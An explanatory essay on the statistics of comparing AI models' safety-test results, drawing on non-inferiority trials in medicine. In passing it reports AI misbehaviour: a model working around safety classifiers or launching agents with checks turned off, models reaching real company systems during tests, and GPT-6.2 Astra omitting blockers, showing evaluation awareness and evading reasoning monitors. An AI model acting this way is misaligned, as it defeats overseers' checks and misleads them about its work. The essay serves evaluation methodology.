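System cards often give each model's score its own error bar. Two scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, though many readers assume they can't. Suppose two models each answer 73 harmful prompts, and one never fails while the other fails on six, or 8.2%. A standard method for small samples gives 95% intervals of 0 to 5.0% for the first model and 3.8% to 16.8% for the second. These intervals overlap, but the difference is significant.

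Fisher's exact test shows why. If the two models were equally safe and the six failures fell at random among the 146 answers, all six would belong to the same model only about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold.

The overlap rule fails because it assumes both scores are wrong in opposite directions at once, which is less likely than either error alone. If both error bars extend a distance *L* on each side, they stop overlapping only when the scores are 2*L* apart, but the difference is significant at about 1.4*L*. Calculating one interval for the difference itself is better.

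Anthropic wrote in its card for Opus 5.5 that the model's election-integrity results were slightly lower than Opus 5's but "within the margin of error". That could mean that the interval for the difference includes zero, or only that the two models' error bars overlap. Neither would show that the models are equally good, which requires showing that the difference falls within a margin fixed in advance. A card that reports dozens of comparisons will also contain some statistically significant differences that are due to chance.

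### Running both models on the same scenarios

Developers usually run both models on the same scenarios. Some scenarios are hard for every model, and comparing the scores scenario by scenario cancels out that shared difficulty. Developers lose much of this benefit if they analyse the scores as if each model had faced different scenarios.

Let *b* be the share of scenarios in which only the old model fails, and *c* the share in which only the new model fails. The difference between the failure rates is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

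*SE* = √[ (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n* ].

Scenarios that both models pass or both fail don't affect the difference in their failure counts. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, compares the number of scenarios that only the old model failed with the number that only the new model failed.

Suppose one model fails on 6 of 73 prompts and another fails on 12. Fisher's test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.2. But if the second model failed on the same six prompts as the first and six more, it did worse on all six prompts where the results differed. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 0.03, the chance of getting all heads or all tails in six coin tosses.

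How much pairing reduces the number of scenarios needed depends on how often the models fail together. At the same failure rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, if Opus 5.5 fails every scenario that Mythos 5.2 fails, then *b* is 0.2%, *c* is zero, and about 3,900 shared scenarios would be enough. If Opus 5.5 fails only half of those scenarios, the number rises to about 65,000. If the models' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and the developer still needs 122,000.

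Readers can't work out from two percentages which case applies. They also need the counts of scenarios in which both models failed, neither did, or only one did. The developer can publish these counts in one small table without revealing the scenarios.

Variation between runs of the same prompt makes it less likely that two models fail on the same scenario. Averaging several runs of each scenario reduces this variation, but it doesn't show how the models would do on scenarios outside the test.

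### Scenarios that come in groups

The sample sizes so far apply to independent scenarios, but developers often write a few templates and generate many variations of each. If a model fails on one variation, it will probably fail on the next one too, so the second failure adds less information than the first.

Statisticians correct for correlation between results in the same group with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of scenarios in a group and *ρ* is the correlation. Dividing the number of scenarios by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that groups of 25 with a correlation of just 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. A benchmark of 1,000 scenarios grouped this way is about as informative as 294 independent ones.

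Large totals can hide this kind of grouping. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) draws on more than 24,000 interactions with models. But in its English question-answering experiment, every pairing of an attacking model with a target used the same 500 passages, with three types of misleading question about each. If results for the same passage have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 questions in one pairing provide about as much information as 750 independent ones.

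Repeated runs of one scenario also form a group. Anthropic reported a 21% rate of unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test of Mythos 5, based on 43 runs of a single hacking challenge. The 95% interval is about 11% to 35%, but it applies only to further attempts at the same challenge. Another thousand runs would narrow the interval without showing how the model behaves on any other task.

Kaur found another example in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a much older model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that the model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Users would care about the share of responses that are harmful, and the card doesn't state how many of the 1,640 were.

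A developer that knows which scenarios belong together can fix this by calculating the difference between the two models within each group, then calculating the standard error from how much those differences vary between groups. This accounts for both pairing and grouping. It also shows that adding a new type of scenario is usually more useful than adding another variation of an old one.

### When neither model fails

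For the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, a developer hopes to see no failures. But two models with perfect scores can still have very different failure rates. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the number in AdvBench, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. If two models both have perfect AdvBench scores, one could therefore never fail while the other fails once in 174 requests.

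Kaur measures how much a clean result should change a person's mind. Suppose someone is unsure whether a model's harm rate is *p* or half of that. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

*Λ* = [ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2) ]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence either way, and a ratio of 0.5 means the result doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate.

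If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, then 138 prompts without a failure double the odds that it is 0.5%. Passing all 520 AdvBench prompts raises those odds about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. But if the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, passing all 520 multiplies the odds of the lower rate by only about 1.3, which should move someone from 50% confidence in that rate to about 56%. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would still get a perfect score on AdvBench 59% of the time.

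A single failure may also be weaker evidence than it looks. When the higher of the two rates being compared is 1%, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. When the higher rate is 0.1%, the same result slightly favours the higher rate. A journalist who finds one bad answer has shown that the model can fail, but not that it fails more often than another model.

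Kaur's numbers depend on the trials being approximately independent. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the fourteenfold change in the odds at the 1% rate shrinks to about fourfold. Kaur treats this correction as approximate, but grouping always makes a clean result less informative, because a model that resists one version of an attack is likely to resist the others.

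For the rarest harms, a benchmark large enough to show a difference would be impractical. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a limit and finds that, when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a perfect score can't double the odds that a model is safer. Nobody knows whether the harms that most worry governments are that rare.

Skilled attackers can get around this limit if they succeed against unsafe models much more often than against safe ones. If a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. If the team would break the safe model 85% of the time instead, a failed attempt is much weaker evidence. A developer can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by testing the team on a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that hardly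 any laboratory reports the result.

If an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the prompts are not independent tests. A second trial would need a fresh start, preferably with different people.

### What incidents in real use can add

Even a very large test covers only the prompts its developer chose. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This difference is partly deliberate, since the benchmark prompts are written to resemble attacks and the sample consisted of ordinary use. But finding no failures on one kind of request doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be on another kind, unless there is reason to think the two are related.

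Data from real use avoids this problem, and there is much more of it. If an older model causes a certain harm once in ten million conversations, a developer would need about 470 million conversations with each model to show that the newer one has halved the rate. No benchmark is that large, but a popular chatbot could have that many conversations.

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, the amount of use in which they could have happened. Both numbers can be hard to define. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the original search had missed. It then searched about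 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found no others as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger search included many transcripts in which such an incident could hardly have happened. The four incidents also weren't independent, since all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet.

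Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This figure is a useful upper limit on what the monitor caught, but comparing it with another model's rate would require the counts for both models and a monitor that catches the same share of incidents in each.

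Driverless cars are a good example of what incident rates can show, because miles are an obvious measure of exposure and governments have recorded human crashes for decades. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied Waymo's driverless taxis. The taxis had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, that is about four crashes instead of the 20 expected at the human rate, a large enough difference to rule out chance.

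The team published a larger peer-reviewed study in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles through January of that year. Waymo's rates were significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag opened, and crashes with a suspected serious injury. Its rate of injury crashes involving other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. The researchers also examined 11 types of crash separately and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse, though the rarer types had too few crashes to rule out a worse rate.

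Fatal crashes are too rare to compare, even with this much driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 3/*n* approximation gives the same answer. Researchers therefore compare injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to measure, and assume that deaths will follow the same pattern.

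Several things besides driving quality can change these rates. Taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco drive on different roads from the average American, so the researchers adjusted the human figures to match Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types. Police records miss many minor human crashes, but US rules made Waymo report its minor ones, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo unless the researchers correct for it. The 56.7 million miles also combine different versions of Waymo's software, so the average may not describe the current version. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, although the crash reports come from a federal database.

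Comparisons of AI models have the same problems, often in a worse form. Customers may give a new model harder and riskier work because it is more capable, so it could cause more incidents even if it is safer on any given task. A developer may change its filters the same week it releases the model. Users may also report more incidents after a scandal, and a model that hides its mistakes well will have fewer reported incidents than one that discloses them. A conversation is also a less consistent unit than a mile of driving, since it can be a request for a recipe or several days of work on a company's servers.

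A developer can remove many of these differences by randomly assigning users or tasks to the old and new models during the same weeks, with the same safeguards and monitoring. Medical researchers randomise patients for the same reason. Randomising wouldn't help with incidents that nobody notices, and it would be wrong if the developer already had good reason to think one model was dangerous. But most new models replace an older one gradually, and a randomised comparison during those weeks would be much better evidence than comparing this year's incidents with last year's.

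### Current advice on error bars

Most of this is standard statistics, and AI researchers have begun to recommend it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic advised developers to report standard errors, correct them for groups of related questions, analyse paired differences when models answer the same questions, and calculate how large a test needs to be before running it.

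Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warned in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the usual formula makes error bars too narrow in small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that formula for large samples. With 73 prompts and no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which suggests that the model can never fail. Other methods avoid this, including the one that gave the interval of 0 to 5.0%.

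*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between how well a model does on a fixed set of questions and how well it would do on all the similar questions that set is supposed to represent. Error bars are usually wider for the broader set, because they also have to account for which questions were chosen. A claim that one model is safer than another almost always concerns the broader set, so error bars calculated for the fixed set would make the claim look better supported than it is.

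Kaur proposes that developers publish, for each type of harm, the number of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within groups, a confidence interval and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. Developers already have most of this information after a test, but they rarely publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine included the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret such a result.

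## What must be shown to claim that a model is no less safe?

Developers often want to claim only that a new model is no less safe than the last one, because its advantage is something else, such as a lower price or better coding. Testing both models and finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that they are about equally safe. The tests may have missed a real difference, which is more likely when the developer tests less.

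With three scenarios per model, no result can be significant at the 5% level. Even if the new model fails all three and the old one passes all three, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.1. With 100 scenarios per model, the test can detect very large differences, but it will miss an increase in the failure rate from 3.3% to 6.6% more than 80% of the time. If "no significant difference" counted as proof of equal safety, a developer could always obtain it by testing each model on only three scenarios.

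Medical researchers avoid this by using non-inferiority trials. They start from the assumption that the new treatment is unacceptably worse than the old one, and they need enough data to reject that assumption. A very small trial will usually fail to show non-inferiority because it has too little data.

### The decision rule

Let *W* be the worsening, *p*(new) − *p*(ref), and let *M* be the margin, the largest worsening that the test may leave open. The two hypotheses are

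*H*₀: *W* ≥ *M* (the new model is unacceptably worse)

*H*₁: *W* < *M* (it is not).

The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for *W* and may claim non-inferiority only if the upper limit is below *M*. A new model that is exactly *M* worse will pass only 2.5% of the time.

In a superiority trial, the improvement that researchers hope for only affects how many patients they recruit. In a non-inferiority trial, the margin is also part of the analysis, as Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass*, so changing it afterwards can change the verdict. With a margin of one percentage point, the interval can fall in six positions:

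| 95% interval for the worsening, in points | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to −0.2 | Entirely below zero | Safer, and so also no less safe |
| −0.5 to 0.6 | Includes zero, stays below the margin | No less safe, but not shown to be safer |
| −0.4 to 1.5 | Includes both zero and the margin | Inconclusive |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Between zero and the margin | Less safe, by an amount the margin allows |
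| 0.3 to 1.6 | Above zero, includes the margin | Less safe, possibly by too much |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | Entirely above the margin | Less safe by too much |

The second and third results both count as "no significant difference", but only the second supports a claim that the new model is no less safe. In the fourth, the new model is both non-inferior and demonstrably worse, which can happen when the test is very large or the margin is very wide. A developer with this result could truthfully claim non-inferiority, but should also tell customers that the model got slightly worse.

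A developer who hopes to show that a model is safer, not just no less safe, can use the same confidence interval to test first for non-inferiority and then for superiority. Schumi and Wittes explain that this order needs no statistical correction. Switching from superiority to non-inferiority is riskier. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) says this switch is rarely acceptable once a trial has started, partly because nobody will have fixed a suitable margin in advance. A developer who tried to show an improvement, failed, and then announced that the models were "similar" would be making the same switch.

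### How medicine sets a margin

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the usual method in its 2016 guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness*. When an effective drug already exists, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. But showing that the new drug is only a little worse doesn't prove it works unless the researchers know how much good the existing drug does. They therefore set the margin in two steps.

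**M1** is the full effect over a placebo that the existing drug can be relied on to have. Researchers usually estimate it from earlier trials and take the cautious end of the confidence interval. **M2** is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept, and it can't be larger than M1. In the EMA's example, earlier trials put the existing drug's advantage over placebo between 10 and 16 points, so M1 is 10. A margin of 4 would preserve at least 6 of those 10 points, or 60%.

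This works only if the trial can detect a difference between treatments when there is one (**assay sensitivity**) and the existing drug still has roughly the effect it had in the earlier trials (**constancy**). If better general care has reduced that effect from 10 points to 3, a new drug that is 4 points less effective than the existing one could pass the trial and still be worse than a placebo.

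The FDA's guidance is about effectiveness. Safety needs a different kind of margin, because it depends on how much extra harm people would tolerate, which no earlier placebo trial can establish. The EMA's draft describes non-inferior safety as showing that a treatment does not cause "an unacceptably large increase in the risk" of an adverse reaction. The margin should have a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk, and the comparison should usually be with the best available treatment.

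The draft also says that researchers shouldn't choose a margin just because their trial can achieve it. If a trial of feasible size can't exclude an important difference, they should admit this. They also can't justify a wider margin with other advantages they expect the new drug to have, though regulators may weigh those advantages later if the trial confirms them.

### Drug trials that tested for extra harm

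Concern about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone led to the best-known safety margins. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2007), Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials and found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Companies had designed the trials mainly to measure blood sugar, and few of the trials had enough heart attacks to reveal a problem.

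In December 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events in patients on the new drug with the rate in a control group. If the upper confidence limit for the ratio of the two rates was 1.8 or higher, the evidence was not good enough for approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company generally had to run another trial afterwards to show that the limit was below 1.3. If the limit was below 1.3 before approval, the company generally didn't need to run that trial.

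The two limits require very different amounts of evidence. If the drug truly adds no risk and the two groups are the same size, a trial with 80% power needs about

events = 31.4 / (ln *R*)²,

where *R* is the limit and the events are the total in both groups. That gives about 91 events for a limit of 1.8 and 456 for a limit of 1.3. The FDA's two-stage rule let useful drugs reach patients after a fairly small study had excluded a large danger, and then required a bigger study to look for a smaller one.

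One of these trials also showed that the conclusion can depend on the choice of endpoint. Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues (2013), in *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, randomly assigned 16,492 patients to saxagliptin or a placebo. The ratio for the primary endpoint, which combined cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, was 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12, so saxagliptin passed easily. But 3.5% of patients on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on the placebo, a statistically significant increase of 27%.

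In March 2020 the FDA proposed new guidance without the two limits. The completed trials had not found that the new diabetes drugs increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and some of the drugs had reduced it. The proposal asked companies for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, including enough older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. It would check for a wider range of harms but drop the explicit test of non-inferiority.

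The PRECISION trial compared celecoxib, naproxen and ibuprofen, three drugs that patients were already taking. After Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, doctors worried about celecoxib, a related drug made by Pfizer. Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues randomly assigned 24,081 arthritis patients with an elevated heart risk to one of the three drugs and reported the results in *Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis* (2016). To count as non-inferior, celecoxib needed an observed ratio no higher than 1.12 and an upper confidence limit no higher than 1.33.

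Among patients on celecoxib, 2.3% died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. The ratio of the risk on celecoxib to the risk on naproxen was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.13). Compared with ibuprofen, it was 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04). Celecoxib met the trial's standard for being no less safe for the heart than either drug, but both intervals include 1, so the trial didn't show that it was safer.

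The trial was seriously weakened because 68.8% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug. People who have stopped taking any of the three drugs are likely to have similar risks, which makes the drugs look more alike. The researchers had anticipated this and planned a second analysis of events during treatment, with a looser limit of 1.40, which celecoxib also met. Critics also noted that most celecoxib patients took a fairly low dose, so the result is weaker evidence about higher doses.

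### A margin for an AI model

Suppose a developer wants to replace a model that fails in 3.3% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5's rate in Anthropic's sandbox test, and chooses a margin of one percentage point. If the two models are equally safe, the number of independent scenarios needed per model is

*n* = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *M*²,

for 80% power and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. With *p* = 0.033 and *M* = 0.01, this gives about 5,000. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number to about 20,000.

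In the 5,000-scenario test, the confidence interval extends about 0.7 points on either side of the observed difference. The new model can therefore do only about 0.3 points worse in the test and still pass. If the old model fails 165 times, the new one can fail at most 179 times.

A large developer can manage these numbers. With 54,000 independent tasks per model, the scale of the Codex simulation in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a developer could use a margin of about 0.3 points at the same failure rate. Running both models on the same scenarios can also greatly reduce the number of scenarios needed. If half of each model's failures occur on scenarios where the other model also fails, 2,600 shared scenarios are enough for the one-point margin. A developer needs more scenarios if they are written from a few templates.

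A good score doesn't remove the need for a large test. If Anthropic ran only 359 scenarios per model, Mythos 5.2 could be up to 2.3 points worse than Opus 5.5 despite scoring slightly better, so it would fail a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin.

The FDA's two-stage rule could work well here. A developer could show before release that the new model's failure rate is less than 1.8 times the old one's, which takes about 1,300 scenarios per model at a reference rate of 3.3%. It could then collect enough data during a gradual, randomised rollout to show that the ratio is below 1.3. This would be a poor plan for catastrophic harms, because finding out after release would be too late.

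### Who should choose the margin, and in what units

A developer that chooses its own margin has a reason to make it wide. A wide margin may also help it legally, since European rules give some advantages to models that count as similarly safe to an earlier one. Schumi and Wittes discuss asking expert panels or patients how much benefit they would give up, but doubt that these judgements alone would satisfy regulators. The EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially when evidence is sparse, and refers researchers to its own recommended margins for the diseases that have them.

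For AI, who should set the margin depends on the harm. Business customers can judge how many more deleted files they would accept in return for faster work. But they have no right to accept a greater risk of a biological attack on everyone else's behalf, so a public authority should set that margin. Until one does, a developer could at least publish its margin and its reasons before running the test. It should also publish the confidence interval, so that customers with stricter requirements can apply a smaller margin.

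The one-point margin is also absolute, so the relative increase it allows depends on the reference model's failure rate. If that rate is 3.3%, the margin allows up to 4.3%, which is about 30% higher. For a reference model that fails 0.1% of the time, it allows up to 1.1%, which is eleven times as high. A developer could then call a model with a much higher failure rate "no less safe" and have statistical support for the claim.

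A **relative margin** limits the ratio of the two models' failure rates, as the FDA's diabetes rule did. A limit of 1.3 would let a rate of 0.1% rise only to 0.13%, but showing that a new model meets this limit takes about 230,000 scenarios per model, compared with about 6,700 when the old model's rate is 3.3%. Relative margins are too loose when failures are common. If the old model fails 20% of the time, a limit of 1.3 allows 26%, or six more failures per hundred scenarios. The safest policy is to set both kinds of margin and require the new model to meet the stricter one.

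### Why a bad test makes models look equally safe

Careless work usually hurts the researchers' case in a superiority trial, because random mistakes hide the improvement they hope to find, but it helps their case in a non-inferiority trial. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial in which a mix-up gives half the patients in each group the new drug and the other half the old one. The two groups would do about equally well, however bad the new drug was, so the researchers would probably conclude that it was non-inferior.

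A weak judge has a similar effect in an AI test. Suppose the new model's true failure rate is 4.3% and the old one's is 3.3%, so the new model is worse by exactly the one-point margin and should pass only 2.5% of the time. If the judge catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, the measured failure rates will average about 4.5% and 3.9%. With 5,000 scenarios per model, the new model will pass about 18% of the time.

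More testing makes this worse, because a larger test measures the wrong difference more precisely. The new model passes about 55% of the time with 20,000 scenarios and almost always with 100,000. The EMA warns that a non-inferiority result may be impossible to interpret when assay sensitivity is in doubt.

Developers can unintentionally weaken a test in many other ways. They might use old attacks that no longer work on any recent model, or leave on an outer filter that blocks most requests before they reach either model. They might also count runs that crashed or timed out as safe. If a fifth of each model's runs time out regardless of what the model would have done, counting them as safe shrinks the measured difference between the models by a fifth. The EMA's draft addresses a similar problem with missing data. Under the draft, researchers should include nearly all randomised patients in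 the analysis and plan for the case in which the new treatment really is worse, since a false pass is most likely then.

### OpenAI's claim about GPT-6.2

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November 2026, it said that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention problems that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI also said that added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

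Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's claim that the models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations". Neither this wording nor Anthropic's "similar to that of Opus 4.8" states a margin, so both claims describe scores and don't establish non-inferiority.

The word "most" is also a problem, because a model is no less safe overall only if it passes on every harm that matters, and OpenAI reported two tests on which the new models did worse. Saxagliptin had a similar result, with no increase in heart attacks but more heart failure. The new models' better behaviour in the workplace tasks may still make them a good choice, but it doesn't make a worse result on honesty non-inferior.

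Requiring the new model to pass every test takes more testing. If it is as safe as the old one, and there are ten independent tests with 80% power each, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many scenarios per test, or 10,000 instead of 5,000.

The choice of reference model also matters to some customers. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, but a business that now uses GPT-6 Sol would want to know whether the new Sol is less safe than the old one.

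OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, similar scores could hide a real decline in safety. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. His argument is plausible but hard to confirm. The EMA advises using a stricter margin in trials with known departures from constancy, and that makes sense here too.

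Testing models in only one set-up can hide a difference between them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes external tests of the model with different layers of protection switched on. With the outer biological filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. Every variant refused when all the production safeguards were on.

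Comparing only the finished products would therefore have revealed no problem. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The episode reflects well on OpenAI's process, but it also shows why anyone claiming that two models are "about the same" needs to specify which safeguards were on.

A claim that met the non-inferiority rule might read: "On each of these eight tests, we can say with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate is less than one percentage point above GPT-6 Astra's. On these two, its failure rate is higher by the following amounts." This is longer than "about the same", but a reader could check it, and a later test could prove it wrong.

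### Small losses add up

A new model can pass a non-inferiority test even if it is worse than the old one. If its true failure rate is 3.8%, half a percentage point above the old model's, it will pass the 5,000-scenario test with a margin of one percentage point about 27% of the time. A developer who gets five independent attempts, for instance by retesting with new scenarios after each failed test, has about a 79% chance of passing at least once.

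The model that passes may become the reference for the next one. If two successive models each lose half a point, the total loss equals the whole one-point margin, but each comparison measures only half of it. Schumi and Wittes describe the same problem in medicine, where it is called **biocreep**. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C is slightly worse than drug B, then C may be much worse than A, or even worse than a placebo, although each drug passed its own trial.

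Larger tests don't prevent this. Suppose each new release fails 0.2 points more often than the one before, and the developer uses 20,000 scenarios per model and a one-point margin:

| Release | True failure rate | Chance of passing against the previous release | Chance of passing against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | – | – |
| First | 3.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Second | 3.7% | 99% | 90% |
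| Third | 3.9% | 99% | 57% |
| Fourth | 4.1% | 98% | 18% |
| Fifth | 4.3% | 98% | 2.5% |

If the developer compares each release only with the one before, all five will probably pass, even though the fifth fails 30% more often than the original. Comparing every release with the original would almost certainly stop the fifth and probably the fourth.

Five releases can happen quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published a card for an October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. It published a card for GPT-6.1 Terra, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 26 October and released GPT-6.2 three weeks later. These models aren't all successors to one another, but at this pace small losses have many chances to accumulate.

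A developer must be able to run the old model again to keep it as a fixed reference, because the tests change too. According to its change log, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. This was the right approach because scores from the old versions might not be comparable. The log also lists a correction to Astra's scores on a health test that OpenAI had run with the wrong configuration. Left uncorrected, the mistake would have distorted every later comparison with Astra on that test.

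Many of the tests themselves do carry over. For example, the October card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both include one called Blocker Deception. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This can catch the return of an old weakness, but it can't measure new ones.

But if the reference never changes and models become much safer over several years, a later model could lose most of that progress and still be no less safe than the reference. The developer should therefore adopt a model as the new reference whenever it is shown to be significantly safer on the endpoint in question, but never just because it is newer. This fits the EMA's preference for comparing risks with those of the best available treatment.

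### AI has no placebo

One objection is that AI developers lack the evidence that made this method work in medicine. Drug researchers can derive a margin from decades of placebo-controlled trials, but AI developers have no placebo and no settled estimate of how much harm a given safeguard prevents. New attacks can also change that estimate within weeks, so it would be very bold to assume that a safeguard's effect stays constant.

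The objection is strong against using M1 and M2 to set AI margins, but safety margins in medicine aren't usually set that way. The FDA's limits of 1.8 and 1.3 were judgements about how much additional risk was tolerable while evidence accumulated. A developer can also run the old and new models on the same scenarios and measure the difference directly, so it doesn't need to assume that an effect from an earlier study still holds.

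AI developers can also make something like a placebo, a model without safeguards. SecureBio, for example, tested an unreleased variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had none of the biological safeguards. In drug testing, the EMA considers it scientifically best to compare three groups, given the new drug, the old drug or a placebo, but notes that giving patients a placebo is often hard to justify. A developer can run an unprotected model in a secure environment without denying anyone treatment.

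Such a variant is most useful for checking assay sensitivity. If a test can't tell the unprotected model from the protected one, it can't show that two protected models are equally safe. A more demanding check would use a model known to be worse than the reference by about the margin. A test that passed that model more than occasionally would be too weak to support any claim.

However, the unprotected variant is a poor guide to how large the margin should be. Suppose the unprotected model fails 60% of the time and the old model 3.3%. The safeguards then lower the failure rate by 56.7 percentage points. A rule requiring the new model to preserve 95% of that reduction would still allow it to fail 6.1% of the time, nearly twice as often as the old one. The EMA makes the same point about drugs, that a treatment's large effect does not by itself make it acceptable to lose a large part of that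 effect.

A margin is harder to set for an AI test than for a drug trial, because a heart attack in a drug trial is the harm itself, while a failure in an AI test is usually a sign of possible harm. Nobody knows how many real incidents correspond to one additional failure per hundred adversarial scenarios, so it is hard to tell whether a one-point margin is cautious or reckless. Data on real incidents can help with common harms such as deleted files. But for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, ruling out even a 30% increase would take about 23 million scenarios per model. A developer in that position should follow the EMA's advice and acknowledge that it cannot show non-inferiority.

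## Where do rules already let a developer rely on being no less safe?

For the worst harms, a developer can rarely show that a new model is no less safe than an older one by counting failures. European rules still let the developer skip some outside testing and disclosure if it can argue, using evidence that is easier to obtain, that the new model is about as safe as an accepted older one.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the rule in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. Developers who follow it must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model;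 and large-scale manipulation.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories to the code, and xAI as a signatory to this chapter only. The Commission's AI Office enforces the underlying rules, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them.

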